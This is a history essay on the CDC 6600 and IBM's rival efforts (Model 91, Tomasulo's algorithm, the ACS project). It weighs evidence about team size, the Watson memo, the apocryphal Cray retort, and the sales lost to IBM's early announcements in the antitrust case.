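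Thornton then repeated the calculation for 100 values of x, keeping a, b and c the same. Each pass through the loop took 66 cycles when the instructions ran one at a time and 41 when they overlapped. Next, he reordered the instructions so that each pass began by finishing and storing the previous answer while the next multiplications were under way. This cut a pass to 26 cycles, about two-fifths of the original time. On the same hardware, the new order alone saved more than a third of the 41 cycles.

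### Peak speed and ordinary speed

The usual figure for the 6600's peak speed is about 3 megaFLOPS, which is close to the most its arithmetic units could do. By Thornton's timings, each of the two multiplication units could start a new operation every 11 cycles and the addition unit every five, so with no idle cycles the three units would have done about 3.8 million operations a second. His loop ran at 1.2 megaFLOPS before he reordered it and about 1.9 afterwards, when it did five operations in 2.6 microseconds.

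Most scientists wrote their programs in Fortran, a language close to ordinary algebra, rather than writing such loops by hand. A program called a compiler turned the Fortran into instructions. Compiled Fortran programs sustained only about 0.5 megaFLOPS, a sixth of the peak, though *CDC 6600*, an online research file on the machine, gives a figure of up to 1 megaFLOPS for some code. Thornton insisted that his examples were not special cases, but he granted that compilers seldom used the loop store so well, and said that they were improving.

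Even so, the 6600 was about three times as fast as Stretch. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, rated it at about ten times an IBM 7090. Tom Rowan, who planned products at Control Data, remembered the 1604 as faster than the rival 7090. On that evidence, the 6600 was probably nearer ten times as fast as a 1604 than fifty on ordinary work. If so, Cray missed his target by a wider margin than IBM had with Stretch. But IBM had promised its target to a customer, whereas the 6600 met Norris's looser promise of a machine many times more powerful than the 1604.

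### Delivery and price

The first 6600 was more likely delivered in autumn 1964 than in 1965, when some popular accounts say deliveries began. Thornton's 1964 paper gives October 1964, but he wrote it for a conference that same autumn and may have been giving the planned date. According to the research file, Livermore received the first machine in September 1964 and CERN the third on 14 January 1965, which is hard to reconcile with deliveries beginning in 1965. Thelen also lists serial number 1 as Livermore's. The research file is not reliable on every point. It dates the announcement of the 6600 to 28 August 1963, but Watson wrote in a memo that day that Control Data had announced the machine "last week".

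Production started slowly. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which received machine number 7, did not get it until December 1965.

Published prices for the CDC 6600 range from $2.37 million to $10 million. The best single figure for an early, complete system is about $7 million. According to the research file, the Computer History Museum's catalogue lists that price for Livermore's machine, and Thelen has the same figure from the atmospheric research centre. Prices varied partly because customers could order anything from about 32,000 to 131,000 words of memory. The lowest figure may cover only the central processor or a very small system, but nobody seems to have traced its source.

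### The laboratory at Chippewa Falls

As Control Data grew, Cray became impatient with its managers. In 1962 he told Norris that something had to change or he would leave. Norris let him set up a laboratory wherever he liked, and Cray chose land he owned in his home town of Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, about 100 miles east of Minneapolis. Control Data paid for the building. Few managers would have let the most important engineer in the company work a couple of hours' drive from anyone who could supervise him, on a product that most customers would never buy.

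The isolation came late in the project, though. The team had worked on the 6600 for about two years before the move and announced it about a year afterwards. The move itself also took time. The seclusion may have affected the final design, but the team chose its goal and did its early experiments with transistors in Minneapolis.

Cray set the goal and the overall plan for the 6600. He wrote in the foreword to Thornton's book that Thornton was "personally responsible for most of the detailed design", though popular accounts usually name Cray as the designer. The citation for Thornton's 1994 Eckert-Mauchly Award, a leading prize for computer designers, credits him with "inventing the scoreboard for instruction issue", as quoted in *James E. Thornton and the CDC 6600 Design Team*. Les Davis, who had worked with Thornton on the 1604, was the third senior engineer.

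Their way of working suited a small group in one place. Hawley remembered Thornton and Davis designing the 1604's multiplication by plugging in a couple of circuit cards, seeing when the pulses came out, writing that down and adding more cards. Cray would wire part of the console at night, and the next day a colleague would trace the wires to find out what he had done. This was quick but left poor records. Don Pagelkopf took a course on the 1604 after several had gone to customers. He said his class found at least a dozen errors in the logic, only about a third of which had been corrected in the machines upstairs.

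Pagelkopf also thought that one person, or very few, had to settle a computer's overall plan, while many people had to do the detailed design. Another engineer, Maris Bergmanis, agreed that a committee could not define the basic concepts. Both had long worked at a company that designed computers this way, so their view is not independent evidence, but it fits what Kolsky said about Stretch's committee.

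### What the count of 34 leaves out

Watson's memo put the laboratory's staff at 34, including 14 engineers, 4 programmers and the janitor. The other 15 were presumably technicians, assemblers and office staff. Watson introduced the numbers with "I understand that", so he was repeating what somebody had told him. Kolsky recalled a rumour from 1962 that Control Data was designing its machine with "16 men and a janitor". The laboratory may have doubled in size within a year, or the rumour may have changed as it spread, and nobody has produced a staff list that would settle the matter.

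The engineers' recollections make it believable that the team was small. Dennis Grinna moved to Chippewa Falls in 1962 as a junior engineer and worked on testing. Bill Bhend arrived in 1964 for what he called the tail end of the 6600's development. Neither describes a large organisation. But Bhend's arrival in 1964 shows that work and hiring continued after the memo. When the 6600 reached Control Data's site at Arden Hills, Minnesota, the company moved more engineers onto it. Maurice Hutson, one of those engineers, was just out of university and said he was sent because he was the least valuable person in his group.

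The figure of 34 is a rough count of the people in one laboratory in August 1963. The figure of about 300 staff for Stretch in 1959 covers a whole project at a stage when IBM was getting ready to build the machine, so the ratio of the two would exaggerate the difference in team size.

The count also leaves out people at other companies, such as the Fairchild engineers who worked out how to make the fast silicon transistors that the 100-nanosecond cycle required. It leaves out the rest of Control Data too, whose factory built the 6600 and whose salesmen sold it. The company's other products helped to pay for the laboratory. Hawley thought that Control Data sold more than 300 computers of the 160 model and its successor, the 160A, including 50 to the cash register company NCR.

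The weapons laboratories also contributed, as early customers. Livermore, still looking for a successor to Stretch, took the first 6600. This reduced CDC's risk by showing that at least one buyer would pay several million dollars for speed. As with the 1604, such a customer would also accept a computer with very little software.

Software was the weakest part of the project. At the time of the 1604, Control Data had told customers that it would build only hardware and leave the programs to them. It soon had to give up that policy, but the Chippewa laboratory still had just four programmers. The first 6600s ran a simple operating system named after the laboratory. Control Data's fuller system, SCOPE, came later. The atmospheric research centre found SCOPE inadequate and wrote its own system, partly on an older Control Data computer that simulated a 6600. At New York University, Malcolm Harrison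 and Jacob Schwartz wrote a system that let several people use a 6600 at once. Watson's count leaves out the people who wrote SCOPE and these two systems, though customers needed their work to get much use out of the machine.

One problem Thelen describes is that each time a program read or wrote one tape record, the system assigned a peripheral processor, loaded its instructions from disk, moved the record and then released the processor. His group at Control Data rewrote the tape program so that it stayed loaded and served every job using tape.

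The hardware had trouble as well. According to Time's 1968 report *Computers*, debugging the 6600 took longer than Control Data expected, and the company began to lose money. Later machines were dependable. Thelen calculated pi to 500,000 decimal places on a 6600 over a Thanksgiving weekend, in about 60 hours of running time, and remembered machines that ran for months without an unplanned stop. Thornton wrote in his book that transistor failures should have stopped a 6600 less than once in 2,000 hours, although the failure rate he gives works out at about once in 625 hours for a machine with 400,000 transistors. Both intervals are far longer than Stretch's average run between failures of any kind.

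Control Data saved money by designing the 6600 with few people, then spent more than it had planned on making the machine work for customers. Time mentions the debugging first, then says that IBM's announcement of a competing computer made matters worse.

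## IBM's memo and its two replies, 1963 to 1969

IBM's managers had reason to worry about losing the weapons laboratories as customers even before Control Data announced the 6600. After visiting the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, Harwood Kolsky wrote to Emanuel Piore on 20 August 1963 that IBM was about to lose its most prestigious scientific customers. Kolsky remembers that the salesmen were worried too, and that many people told Watson so. Control Data held its press conference the same week, and Watson wrote his memo on 28 August.

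### What Watson asked

Watson sent the two-paragraph memo to seven senior executives, including Piore, Vincent Learson and Watson's brother Arthur. After counting the laboratory's staff, he noted that only one of them, a fairly junior programmer, had a PhD. To an outsider, he wrote, the laboratory had seemed "cost conscious, hard working and highly motivated". He contrasted its "modest effort" with the "vast development activities" of IBM, which had nearly 150,000 employees in 1964, and said he failed to understand how IBM had lost its lead. He wanted the executives' coming meeting at Jenny Lake in Wyoming to give top priority to what IBM was "doing wrong".

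The Computer History Museum's *Watson Jr. memo about CDC 6600* calls the memo "scathing". Watson was annoyed, but he was also asking a question. He mentioned the laboratory's size, thrift and motivation without saying which had mattered.

Many accounts add that when Seymour Cray heard of the memo, he remarked that Mr Watson seemed to have answered his own question, but there is no good evidence that Cray said this. In May 2011 Brian Randell, a computer scientist who had worked on IBM's supercomputer designs in the 1960s, asked about it on a mailing list for historians of computing. He wrote in his message, *Tom Watson and Seymour Cray quotes*, that he had assumed both the memo and the retort were apocryphal until he found the memo in Watson's memoir. He could not authenticate the retort and feared it was "too good to be true".

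Dag Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, replied that the memo was definitely authentic and attached a copy from IBM's archives. He traced the retort to David Lundstrom's 1987 memoir. Lundstrom owned a copy of the memo, which had come to light during the lawsuits against IBM, and had commented, "I believe that Seymour would say that Mr. Watson answered his own question." Lundstrom was guessing at what Cray would say, and Spicer withdrew his own earlier attribution of the line to Cray.

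People soon began quoting Lundstrom's guess as Cray's actual response. *The Wrong Computer*, a letter to the magazine Invention & Technology answering an article from winter 1990, presents it that way. The online research file *CDC 6600* still treated it as genuine in May 2026, citing Charles Murray's book The Supermen, Wikipedia and a museum exhibit. All three are later than Lundstrom's memoir and may just repeat it. Nobody seems to have found a record of the remark from before 1987.

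According to Smotherman, Piore answered Watson's question in a memo on 19 November 1963, putting the 6600's success down to "singleness of purpose". This explanation doesn't depend on the size of the team. Cray's laboratory had one machine to build, while Sperry Rand and IBM had both moved engineers from their supercomputers to other products.

Piore's answer was comfortable for a chief scientist, because it blamed the company's priorities and not its researchers. But it also implied that a large company could try to fix the problem by giving a group one task and leaving it alone. Watson tried this in 1965, after a more conventional effort had failed to satisfy him.

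### Project X joins System/360

The executives met at Jenny Lake in the first week of September 1963. Watson told the Poughkeepsie laboratory to move ahead with Project X as fast as possible. He also told the research division to design a machine of the "highest attainable performance", well beyond both the 6600 and Project X, which revived Project Y.

Project X now became the top model of the family that IBM would announce as System/360, so it had to run the same programs as the smaller models. The 6600 did not have to be compatible with any earlier Control Data computer. Later in September a committee chaired by Amdahl assumed a cycle time of 60 nanoseconds for Project X, up from the 25 that planners had assumed in mid-1962. The finished computer had a cycle time of 60 nanoseconds.

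IBM mentioned a high-performance "Model 90" in a footnote to the System/360 announcement of April 1964, then announced the Model 92 that August and the Model 91 in November. The Model 91 had less expensive memory so that it could compete more directly with the 6600. It used magnetic cores, the tiny rings found in most computers of the time, while the more expensive version used faster thin films of magnetic metal. In July 1965 IBM gave the name Model 91 to all the versions with core memory and called the thin-film version the Model 95.

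The first Model 91 went to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland in October 1967 and began regular work there in January 1968. Watson had given the project top priority, but this brought forward only the announcement, which came about a year earlier than IBM's April 1962 plan had called for. Delivery came in the year the plan had set, though without that priority the machine might have been late, as Stretch was. Control Data later sued IBM over such early announcements.

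In August 1964 IBM's forecasters estimated a market for 70 machines of the Model 92's size and power, and expected IBM to sell 24 of them. IBM built 15 Model 91s, four of which it kept, and two Model 95s. Other counts of the Model 91 differ, and an online research file, *IBM System/360 Model 91 Customer List and NASA Goddard Deep Dive*, quotes a remark that people had authoritatively given the number as anything from 10 to 20. Smotherman's figures come from a history based on the antitrust case against IBM, and are probably the best available.

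Both Model 95s went to NASA. The IT History Society records that one did most of the Goddard center's data processing for tracking satellites, and that astrophysicists used the other to build mathematical models of the universe.

The Computer History Museum has written that IBM "never actually shipped" its rival to the 6600. IBM never delivered anything under the name Model 92, but the statement is wrong if it refers to the Model 91, which arrived three years after the 6600. IBM described NASA's Model 91 as the fastest and most powerful computer in operation in January 1968, in a photograph caption that Columbia University reproduces in its history of its own Model 91. According to the museum's exhibit, the 6600 held that title until 1969. IBM's caption is publicity, but its claim is plausible for some kinds of work, since the Model 91 had a shorter cycle than the 6600 and could also overlap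 its arithmetic.

IBM stopped taking orders for the Model 90 series in July 1968. Its press release said the programme had met its objectives of advancing the state of the art and serving a limited number of sophisticated customers.

### How Tomasulo's algorithm avoids a stall

The Model 91 had an unusual way of handling instructions that were waiting for numbers. Robert Tomasulo, an IBM engineer, published the method in January 1967, and computer designers still call it Tomasulo's algorithm.

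System/360 programs could use only four floating-point registers, while the 6600 had eight registers for numbers. IBM could not give the Model 91 more without losing compatibility, so programs had to keep putting new results into the same few registers. On the 6600, reusing a register could stop the processor, because the scoreboard held back any instruction that would write to a register still waiting for an earlier result.

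Tomasulo's method works like this:

1. Each arithmetic unit has several waiting slots, called reservation stations. The processor places an instruction in a free slot whether or not the instruction's numbers are ready.
2. For each number the instruction needs, the slot holds either the number itself or a tag. The tag identifies the place the number will come from, such as another slot.
3. The register that will receive the instruction's result also gets a tag, which identifies the instruction's slot. It replaces any older tag in that register.
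4. When a unit finishes, it sends the result and its tag along a shared set of wires, the common data bus. Every slot and register holding the same tag copies the result at once.

Suppose a program multiplies a by b and puts the product in register 1. It then adds c to the value in register 1 and puts the sum in register 2. Finally, it multiplies d by e and puts the result in register 1, because it no longer needs the first product. The table compares the two methods on a machine with two multiplication units and the 6600's timings of ten cycles for a multiplication and four for an addition.

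| Instruction | Scoreboard: sent in cycle | Scoreboard: result ready | Tomasulo: sent in cycle | Tomasulo: result ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a × b into register 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Register 1 + c into register 2 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| d × e into register 1 | 11 | 21 | 3 | 13 |

With the scoreboard, the last multiplication cannot start until cycle 11, although a multiplication unit is free and both its inputs are ready. Tomasulo's method starts it in cycle 3 and lets the instructions behind it move forward too.

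The results are still correct because the two products have different tags. The addition waits for the tag of a × b and takes that product from the bus in cycle 11. By then register 1 holds the tag of d × e, so it does not copy a × b and takes the later product in cycle 13. In effect, the hardware has given the program two registers with the same name, so engineers call this register renaming. *IBM System/360 Model 91*, another online research file, rates the method as technically more powerful than the scoreboard for this reason.

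The method needs circuits in every slot to compare its tags with those on the bus. When several units finish together, their results have to take turns on the bus. The processor still has to stop when it runs out of free slots. IBM used the method only in the Model 91's floating-point unit, where operations took longest and registers were scarcest.

After IBM discontinued the Model 91, the method almost disappeared from commercial computers until Intel used it in the Pentium Pro in November 1995, according to the blog post *The algorithm that outlived its machine* (2026). Fast general-purpose processors now commonly rename registers. The Model 91 therefore had a large influence on later designs, although IBM built only 15. It came from one of IBM's ordinary development laboratories, and its designers had to maintain compatibility.

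### "Go for broke"

Work on Project Y began in earnest in November 1963, under Jack Bertram at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. His group included John Cocke, who had worked on Stretch; Fran Allen, who worked on compilers; and Herb Schorr, who designed the first instruction set. Schorr recruited a former student, Lynn Conway, to write a program that simulated the machine.

In December 1964 Control Data announced the 6800, with a planned cycle of 25 nanoseconds, a quarter of the 6600's. IBM's Model 92, announced only four months earlier, now looked too slow. In a memo of 17 May 1965, which Smotherman quotes in *IBM Advanced Computing Systems (ACS)*, Watson complained that IBM had almost never leaped ahead of Control Data and had "merely responded to their leads". He wanted IBM to set up a separate team and "go for broke" on a machine so much better than the 6800 that it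 would put IBM "far away in the prestige league" in the public's eyes.

Watson had reversed his reasoning since withdrawing Stretch from sale in 1961. He now wrote that such machines were justified "at almost any cost" because the rest of the company could use the technology developed for them. Kolsky and other Stretch veterans had made the same argument four years earlier.

IBM put the new laboratory, Advanced Computing Systems (ACS), in California, the state Kolsky had recommended for a supercomputer laboratory in 1961. The site was close to Livermore and to IBM's disk-drive engineers in San Jose, and far from the company's main development laboratories in New York State. Watson also wanted to copy Cray's success with a small, isolated group. He chose Max Paley, a product manager from Stretch, as the laboratory's director.

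Paley initially had a group of 50 in mind. In the summer of 1965, 12 to 15 people moved from the research centre and 30 engineers came from Poughkeepsie and San Jose, about 45 in all. Smotherman also puts the initial group that summer at about 25, probably because people arrived over several months. They first worked in an old fruit warehouse in Sunnyvale. One veteran remembered "a small team, mostly hand-picked by Jack Bertram", and thought this was why the project was so exciting.

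IBM chose good people for the ACS project. Smotherman and Spicer, in *IBM's Single-Processor Supercomputer Efforts*, count two future winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and five future IBM Fellows. A visitor from Livermore said he had not seen so much talent in one place since the Manhattan Project, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM ACS System* (2010), a notice for an ACS reunion.

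### Several instructions in one cycle

The team held its first full planning conference in August 1965 at Arden House in Harriman, New York. Paley opened it with talk of "an air of destiny". The team planned a computer ten times as fast as the 6800, for delivery in 1968 or 1969. It also stated its goal as a thousand times the speed of an IBM 7090. If a 6600 was equivalent to about ten 7090s, as CERN found, ACS was aiming for roughly a hundred times the speed of a 6600.

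The new machine, the ACS-1, was to have a cycle of 10 nanoseconds. By Thornton's rule of nine inches per nanosecond, a signal can travel only seven and a half feet in that time, a distance shorter than the 6600's longest cables. To fit the cycle, the designers also allowed only six or seven circuits in a row, when eight to ten was more common.

A cycle ten times shorter than the 6600's would give at most about a tenfold gain. The designers planned to get much of the rest by starting several instructions in the same cycle. The 6600 could have many instructions in progress, but it started at most one per cycle, and Amdahl had argued that this was an upper limit. Cocke set out to beat it with an average of one and a half. The plan at Arden House allowed a maximum of five: two address calculations, two arithmetic operations and a branch. By November 1967 the maximum was seven.

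Starting several instructions together makes it harder to keep a program's results correct, because the processor has to check each one against all the unfinished instructions before it, including any that are starting at the same moment. Conway found a way to do this while working on the simulator, and presented it late in 1965. The processor would hold waiting instructions in a queue, with one table showing which registers each would read and another showing which it would write. In every cycle, circuits would compare the tables and start any instruction that did not conflict with an earlier one, even if instructions ahead of it were still waiting. Instructions after a conditional branch would not enter the queue until the processor had worked out which way the program would go.

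IBM's patent attorneys turned down the idea in 1966. Smotherman thinks they mistook it for a version of the 6600's scoreboard. Outsiders also had trouble learning about the team's results. In the 1980s a Cornell professor, H. C. Torng, developed a similar scheme with IBM's sponsorship, but none of his sponsors there knew about the ACS work.

### The dates move

In June 1965 Paley proposed to freeze the design by the end of that year, run a prototype in mid-1967 and have production machines in the second half of 1968. Late in 1965 IBM's technical board agreed to a two-year delay. By March 1967 the team expected to deliver in the third quarter of 1971. After nearly two years of work, expected delivery had gone from about three years away to more than four.

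The main cause was the circuits. The ACS-1 needed between 20 and nearly 40 times as many as a 7090, and they had to sit close together to meet the cycle time. The team therefore depended on chips holding 30 to 50 circuits, each switching in about a nanosecond, which IBM could not yet make. By late 1965 people doubted that the company's planned technology would be ready, and Bertram looked to Motorola, an outside supplier, for faster circuits. In January 1967 IBM's scientific advisers also worried that the hardware would not be ready in time. That April the expected cycle time rose from 10 nanoseconds to 12.5.

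The team expected the processor to run 200 million instructions a second. With a 12.5-nanosecond cycle, this meant averaging two and a half instructions per cycle, well above Cocke's original one and a half. The slower the clock became, the more the machine depended on instructions overlapping well, and for that a new compiler would have to arrange programs to suit the hardware.

The laboratory was also writing its own operating system, and in November 1966 it hired the Computer Sciences Corporation to write a fuller one. Cray's job on the 6600 was much smaller, because his laboratory could leave the transistors to Fairchild and most of the software to others.

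ACS had awkward relations with its intended customers. In July 1965 its designers presented their plans to Los Alamos, whose scientists thought IBM had already frozen the specifications and wasn't sincerely interested in their views. In 1966 IBM's salesmen wanted to offer the machine to Livermore before a competitor won the order, but Paley wrote in October that ACS should make no outside commitment before September 1968. Stretch had given him good reason to be cautious, but as a result ACS never had a customer waiting for a particular machine on a particular date, as Control Data had with Livermore.

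### Amdahl's case for compatibility

Gene Amdahl, who had led the design of System/360, moved to California in September 1964 to spend a term at Stanford. In January 1965 IBM made him a Fellow, which let him choose his own work, and Bob Evans encouraged him to take part in ACS. At Arden House he argued that the new machine should run System/360 programs. He estimated that a compatible design could reach 90 to 95 per cent of the planned performance with at most 5 to 10 per cent more hardware, and could use the software IBM was already writing.

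The project's leaders rejected this. They had chosen 48-bit and 96-bit numbers because scientific customers needed the precision, whereas System/360 used 32 and 64 bits. They also wanted many more registers. When Kolsky reviewed the project's software early in 1967, he pointed out that ACS was trying to replace Control Data's machines, not System/360. If compatibility was going to win over Control Data's customers, IBM should have been making its computer compatible with the 6600.

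Amdahl kept arguing, and in 1967 the managers isolated him. He recalled in an interview thirty years later that anyone they saw talking to him "got called out to a meeting". Early in 1968 they sent him John Earle, a brilliant logic designer whom they considered unmanageable. Earle had designed the part of the ACS-1 that most affected its speed. Amdahl said it took him a little over two weeks to persuade Earle that a compatible machine could compete, and that Earle then designed one slightly faster than the ACS-1 at about 75 per cent of the cost.

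Amdahl also had a financial argument. He believed that IBM's antitrust position required every product to make a profit, and that ACS could never sell enough machines to pay for a new design, new circuits and all-new software. A compatible machine would need no new operating system, and IBM could build smaller versions of it to spread the cost of the circuits over many more customers.

Kolsky reported in April 1968 that IBM's sales division would not mind a few incompatible computers for scientists, but would be very concerned if IBM meant to sell a large number of them. ACS could therefore stay incompatible if it stayed small, but then it would probably lose money.

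### The contest and the cancellation

In March 1968 IBM set up a group to compare the ACS-1 with Amdahl's design on five test programs, and Amdahl's design came out ahead overall. Carl Conti, a group member who had worked on the Model 92, summarised the results in April. He found that the ACS-1's instruction set was better for a machine built purely for speed, but only by 10 to 20 per cent. He thought this advantage mattered less than the choice of algorithm and the quality of the program, and that the ACS-1 depended more on well-arranged programs than Amdahl's design did.

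Neither machine existed, so the group was comparing estimates. Conti also came from Poughkeepsie, whose engineers had built their careers on System/360. But he gave the ACS-1 credit for its better instruction set, which makes his judgement more believable.

Evans then approved a formal contest and came to California in May 1968 with about five technical people to hold it. Amdahl won. IBM made him head of the laboratory and told its staff to build the compatible design, now called the ACS/360. Paley left the company, and Cocke, Schorr and several others left the project. Most of the staff were surprised, because they had understood from the beginning that IBM would never require their machine to be compatible.

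Amdahl then ran into the same financial problem. He asked IBM's pricing staff to look at a family of three machines, the full design and two others with a third and a ninth of its speed. By his account, which Smotherman quotes, the fast machine alone would lose money, the two largest together would break even, and all three would earn a normal profit of 30 per cent before tax. IBM's management refused to build three and kept to its original plan of one. Amdahl recommended closing the laboratory, and IBM cancelled the project in May 1969.

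Amdahl thought IBM gave up the ACS/360 because such fast machines would have upset the prices of its existing computers. Kolsky blames the Poughkeepsie laboratory's other priorities, including the Models 85 and 95, and writes that Amdahl "won the war" but "lost the peace". In both accounts, IBM gave up the machine to protect its ordinary products.

Amdahl also reported a rumour that IBM had always meant to cancel ACS and then use its technology in other products without charging the development costs to them. Nothing else Smotherman has collected supports the rumour, and it doesn't fit well with Watson's request in his memo for a machine the public would notice.

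In August 1969, three months after the cancellation, IBM announced the Model 195, a faster version of the Model 91 with a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data). Like the Model 91, it came from the ordinary laboratory, while the special laboratory hadn't produced a supercomputer. IBM built about 20 Model 195s.

### Why the copy of Cray's laboratory failed

ACS is the closest thing to a direct test of the small-team claim in this period. After losing to a small, isolated laboratory, IBM set up one of its own with outstanding people, but got no machine from it. However, IBM copied only some features of Cray's Chippewa laboratory. ACS began at a similar size, but by 1968 it had more than 200 people, while Cray's laboratory stayed at about 35. ACS still had fewer people than the 300 who had worked on Stretch.

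ACS was far from IBM's headquarters, but it was not independent. A task force compared it with IBM's other large machines between December 1965 and July 1966. The scientific advisers visited in January 1967, Kolsky's committee reported in February, and the comparison with Amdahl's design followed a year later. By early 1968 senior members of the team had noticed they were giving more and more presentations. By contrast, Cray's laboratory submitted a single page for a Control Data planning meeting in December 1964, reporting that work was going to plan.

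Immature circuits delayed ACS, but IBM cancelled it in 1969 over prices and the number of models. Cray's laboratory was late as well. Control Data announced the 6800 in December 1964 but didn't ship the redesigned machine, the 7600, until early 1969. The 7600 was less ambitious than ACS, with a 27-nanosecond cycle nearly three times as long as the ACS target, and Cray finished it while ACS was still waiting for its chips.

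Compatibility can't explain the early delays either, because ACS didn't have to be compatible until May 1968, when it was already three years behind. The laboratory did lose several of its best people because of the switch, along with the instruction set they had designed. If IBM had required compatibility in 1965, as Amdahl wanted, the team would have had much less software to write. But even without the switch, the ACS-1 would have needed chips that IBM couldn't make.

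The goals also changed. Watson had wanted prestige at almost any cost, but the managers who cancelled the project judged it by profit. Even the original task was unclear. George Kennard, who ran the division responsible for developing IBM's computers, remembered ACS as an effort to build one machine, while its staff believed they were to build a series for the national laboratories. ACS lacked what Piore called "singleness of purpose", although its engineers probably felt they had it until 1968.

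The most convincing explanation is that IBM had little use for what ACS was making. A faster scientific computer was good for all of Control Data, because large scientific computers were its main business, but at IBM it threatened the prices of System/360, which earned most of the money. IBM made $934 million in 1969, so it could have afforded to lose money on a supercomputer. Watson came close to this explanation in his memoir, writing that even a design as good as Control Data's "would never fit in with the rest of our product line".

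The engineers' later careers support this. Some left to found MASCOR, which failed in 1970 because it could not raise enough capital. Amdahl resigned that September and started his own company, and about two dozen people from ACS eventually joined him. Their first computer, the 470, drew heavily on the compatible design that won the contest in 1968. NASA received one in 1975, and the 470 sold very well, mostly to customers who already had IBM's software. The same people succeeded once they worked for a company that wanted to sell their machine, although it was a fast general-purpose computer rather than the supercomputer Watson had asked for.

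## Sales, prices and the antitrust case, 1964 to 1973

Control Data won the contest for the largest scientific computers by a wide margin, but IBM remained a company many times its size. The best count of machines comes from the economists Mancke, Fisher and McKie, IBM's expert witnesses in the government's antitrust case, who took it from an exhibit that both sides submitted. Control Data built 94 6600s and 6700s (a 6700 was essentially two 6600s) and 121 other 6000-series machines. IBM built 17 machines in the Model 90 series and kept four.

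The company-wide figures come from Time, except for the number of Model 20s, the smallest System/360 computer, which comes from the three economists.

| Measure | Control Data | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest scientific machines built | 94 | 17 |
| Smaller machines from one product line | 121 other 6000-series models | more than 7,400 Model 20s in the United States by 1970 |
| Revenue | $387 million (fiscal 1968) | $5.3 billion (1967) |
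| Share of the computer market, 1967 | 3.4 per cent | 72.9 per cent |

The 6600 was a good business for Control Data. Between 1964 and 1972 it brought in more than $286 million in revenue and $185 million in gross profit, before deducting research and overheads, which was more than the company had aimed for. Both figures come from a document that IBM offered in court but the judge did not admit as evidence. IBM's economists used it anyway because it agreed with other testimony. IBM wanted to show that its rival had prospered, but the figures are plausible for a machine that sold for several million dollars. In 1967, IBM as a whole took in $286 million in less than three weeks.

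The revenue averages about $3 million for each of the 94 machines, less than half the $7 million price of an early complete system. Some customers rented their machines or bought small configurations, and Control Data also had to cut its prices.

### How an announcement can take sales from a rival

A pre-announcement works on buyers who can wait. Suppose a laboratory can buy only one computer for the next five years. If it buys a 6600 now, it gets five years of work at the 6600's speed. If IBM promises a machine four times as fast for the same price in two years, the laboratory can wait and get three years of work at four times the speed, equal to twelve years on a 6600. Waiting is the better choice, even though the laboratory has no new machine for two years. To match that much work per dollar, Control Data would have to cut its price by more than half.

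The calculation depends on the speed and delivery date of IBM's machine, which the buyer cannot check. If the machine took three years to arrive and was only twice as fast, waiting would give the laboratory the equivalent of four years on a 6600 over a five-year period, so buying a 6600 would have been better.

Such a delay hurts a small company much more than a large one. By the end of 1964 Control Data had five or six orders for the 6600. Five machines at $7 million each would have brought in $35 million, compared with its total United States computer revenue of $88 million that year. If those five customers had put off buying for a year, Control Data would still have had to pay its engineers and run its factory. Renting to them instead would not have helped much in the short run. At $150,000 a month, the highest typical rent Control Data announced for the series, a $7 million machine would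 take almost four years to bring in its price.

IBM's prices also limited what Control Data could charge. Norris, its chairman, and J. W. Lacey, a vice president, testified that they generally set prices 5 to 10 per cent below IBM's. Lacey said orders fell off quickly when prices went much above that level. An IBM price therefore put pressure on Control Data's prices even when the IBM machine was years from delivery.

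### What happened at Bettis and Knolls

The clearest example in the trial record concerns Bettis and Knolls, two government laboratories that designed naval reactors. Control Data offered them 6600s in April 1964, in competition with IBM, Burroughs, Philco and Sperry Rand. Bettis first chose Control Data and Knolls chose Burroughs, but both switched to IBM, which had proposed Model 90s and would install slower Model 70s until the 90s were ready.

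Six months later the government told Control Data that it would reopen negotiations if the company was ready to "sharpen" its pencils. Norris testified that the laboratories then deliberately misled Control Data about IBM's offer, describing a computer with four times the power of the 6600 at a lower price and misstating when IBM could deliver it. In February 1965 Control Data offered a new price, well below both its own earlier price and IBM's. It would install 6600s, replace them with the much faster 6800 when that was ready, and take the 6600s back in trade.

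Control Data won both contracts, "unfortunately", as Norris put it. It missed the delivery dates, paid substantial penalties and ended up with a settlement he called "substantially disadvantageous".

IBM's unfinished machine did cost Control Data money here, but customers made the threat worse by exaggerating it. Control Data also won the orders back with a promise of its own. The 7600, which replaced the 6800, arrived more than 21 months after the first delivery date the company had committed to. At a planning meeting in June 1963, Seymour Cray had also urged Control Data to announce the 6600 and its successor early to "slug" IBM.

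### How many sales did Control Data lose?

Time reported in December 1968 that many potential buyers had held off after IBM's announcement and that Control Data had lost as many as 50 sales. The Computer History Museum makes the stronger claim that IBM's announcements dried up Control Data's sales.

An estimate of 50 lost sales seems too high. IBM's forecasters had expected a total market of about 70 machines of this size, and IBM delivered only 13 of its Model 90s to customers. If Control Data lost 50 sales for good, about 37 of those buyers must have waited for IBM and then bought neither machine, or settled for something smaller. It is more likely that some of them waited a year or two and then ordered a 6600. Control Data would then have kept those sales but received the money later, when it was already short of cash. However, the forecast was too low, since Control Data alone built 94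 of its largest machines, so it cannot rule out a large loss.

On another occasion, Norris gave a different explanation for his company's difficulties, saying that Control Data was losing money in 1966 and 1967 "primarily because of problems with the 6600 computer". Its managers argued over whether to cut back, perhaps by closing the data centres where it sold computer time, and some left because they thought the company was failing. Control Data had told its shareholders that the delay in correcting the 6600 had led to higher penalties and added the cost of altering machines. It had delivered even the first 6600 seven months late.

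Some of the price cuts had nothing to do with IBM. Control Data had lowered the price of the 6600 before its second offer to Bettis and Knolls, because transistors and other parts had become much cheaper in 1963 and 1964. IBM's announcements reduced what Control Data earned from the 6600, but it is unclear by how much, because Control Data's own engineering problems also hurt its earnings in those years.

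### Did IBM expect to deliver?

In the 1969 antitrust case, the government accused IBM of announcing products when it had reason to believe that it probably could not deliver them on time, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995). The government did not object to early announcements in general, which most buyers of large computers want and manufacturers have good reasons to make. It also accused IBM of building "fighting machines", products with unusually low expected profits that IBM introduced mainly to keep customers away from competitors.

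IBM's economists answered that the Model 90 programme predated the 6600's success. Project X dated from 1961, and government customers were asking for faster machines. Control Data's success made IBM spend more on the programme and speed it up. Before the August 1964 announcement, IBM had also learned from the National Security Agency that the new circuits were feasible.

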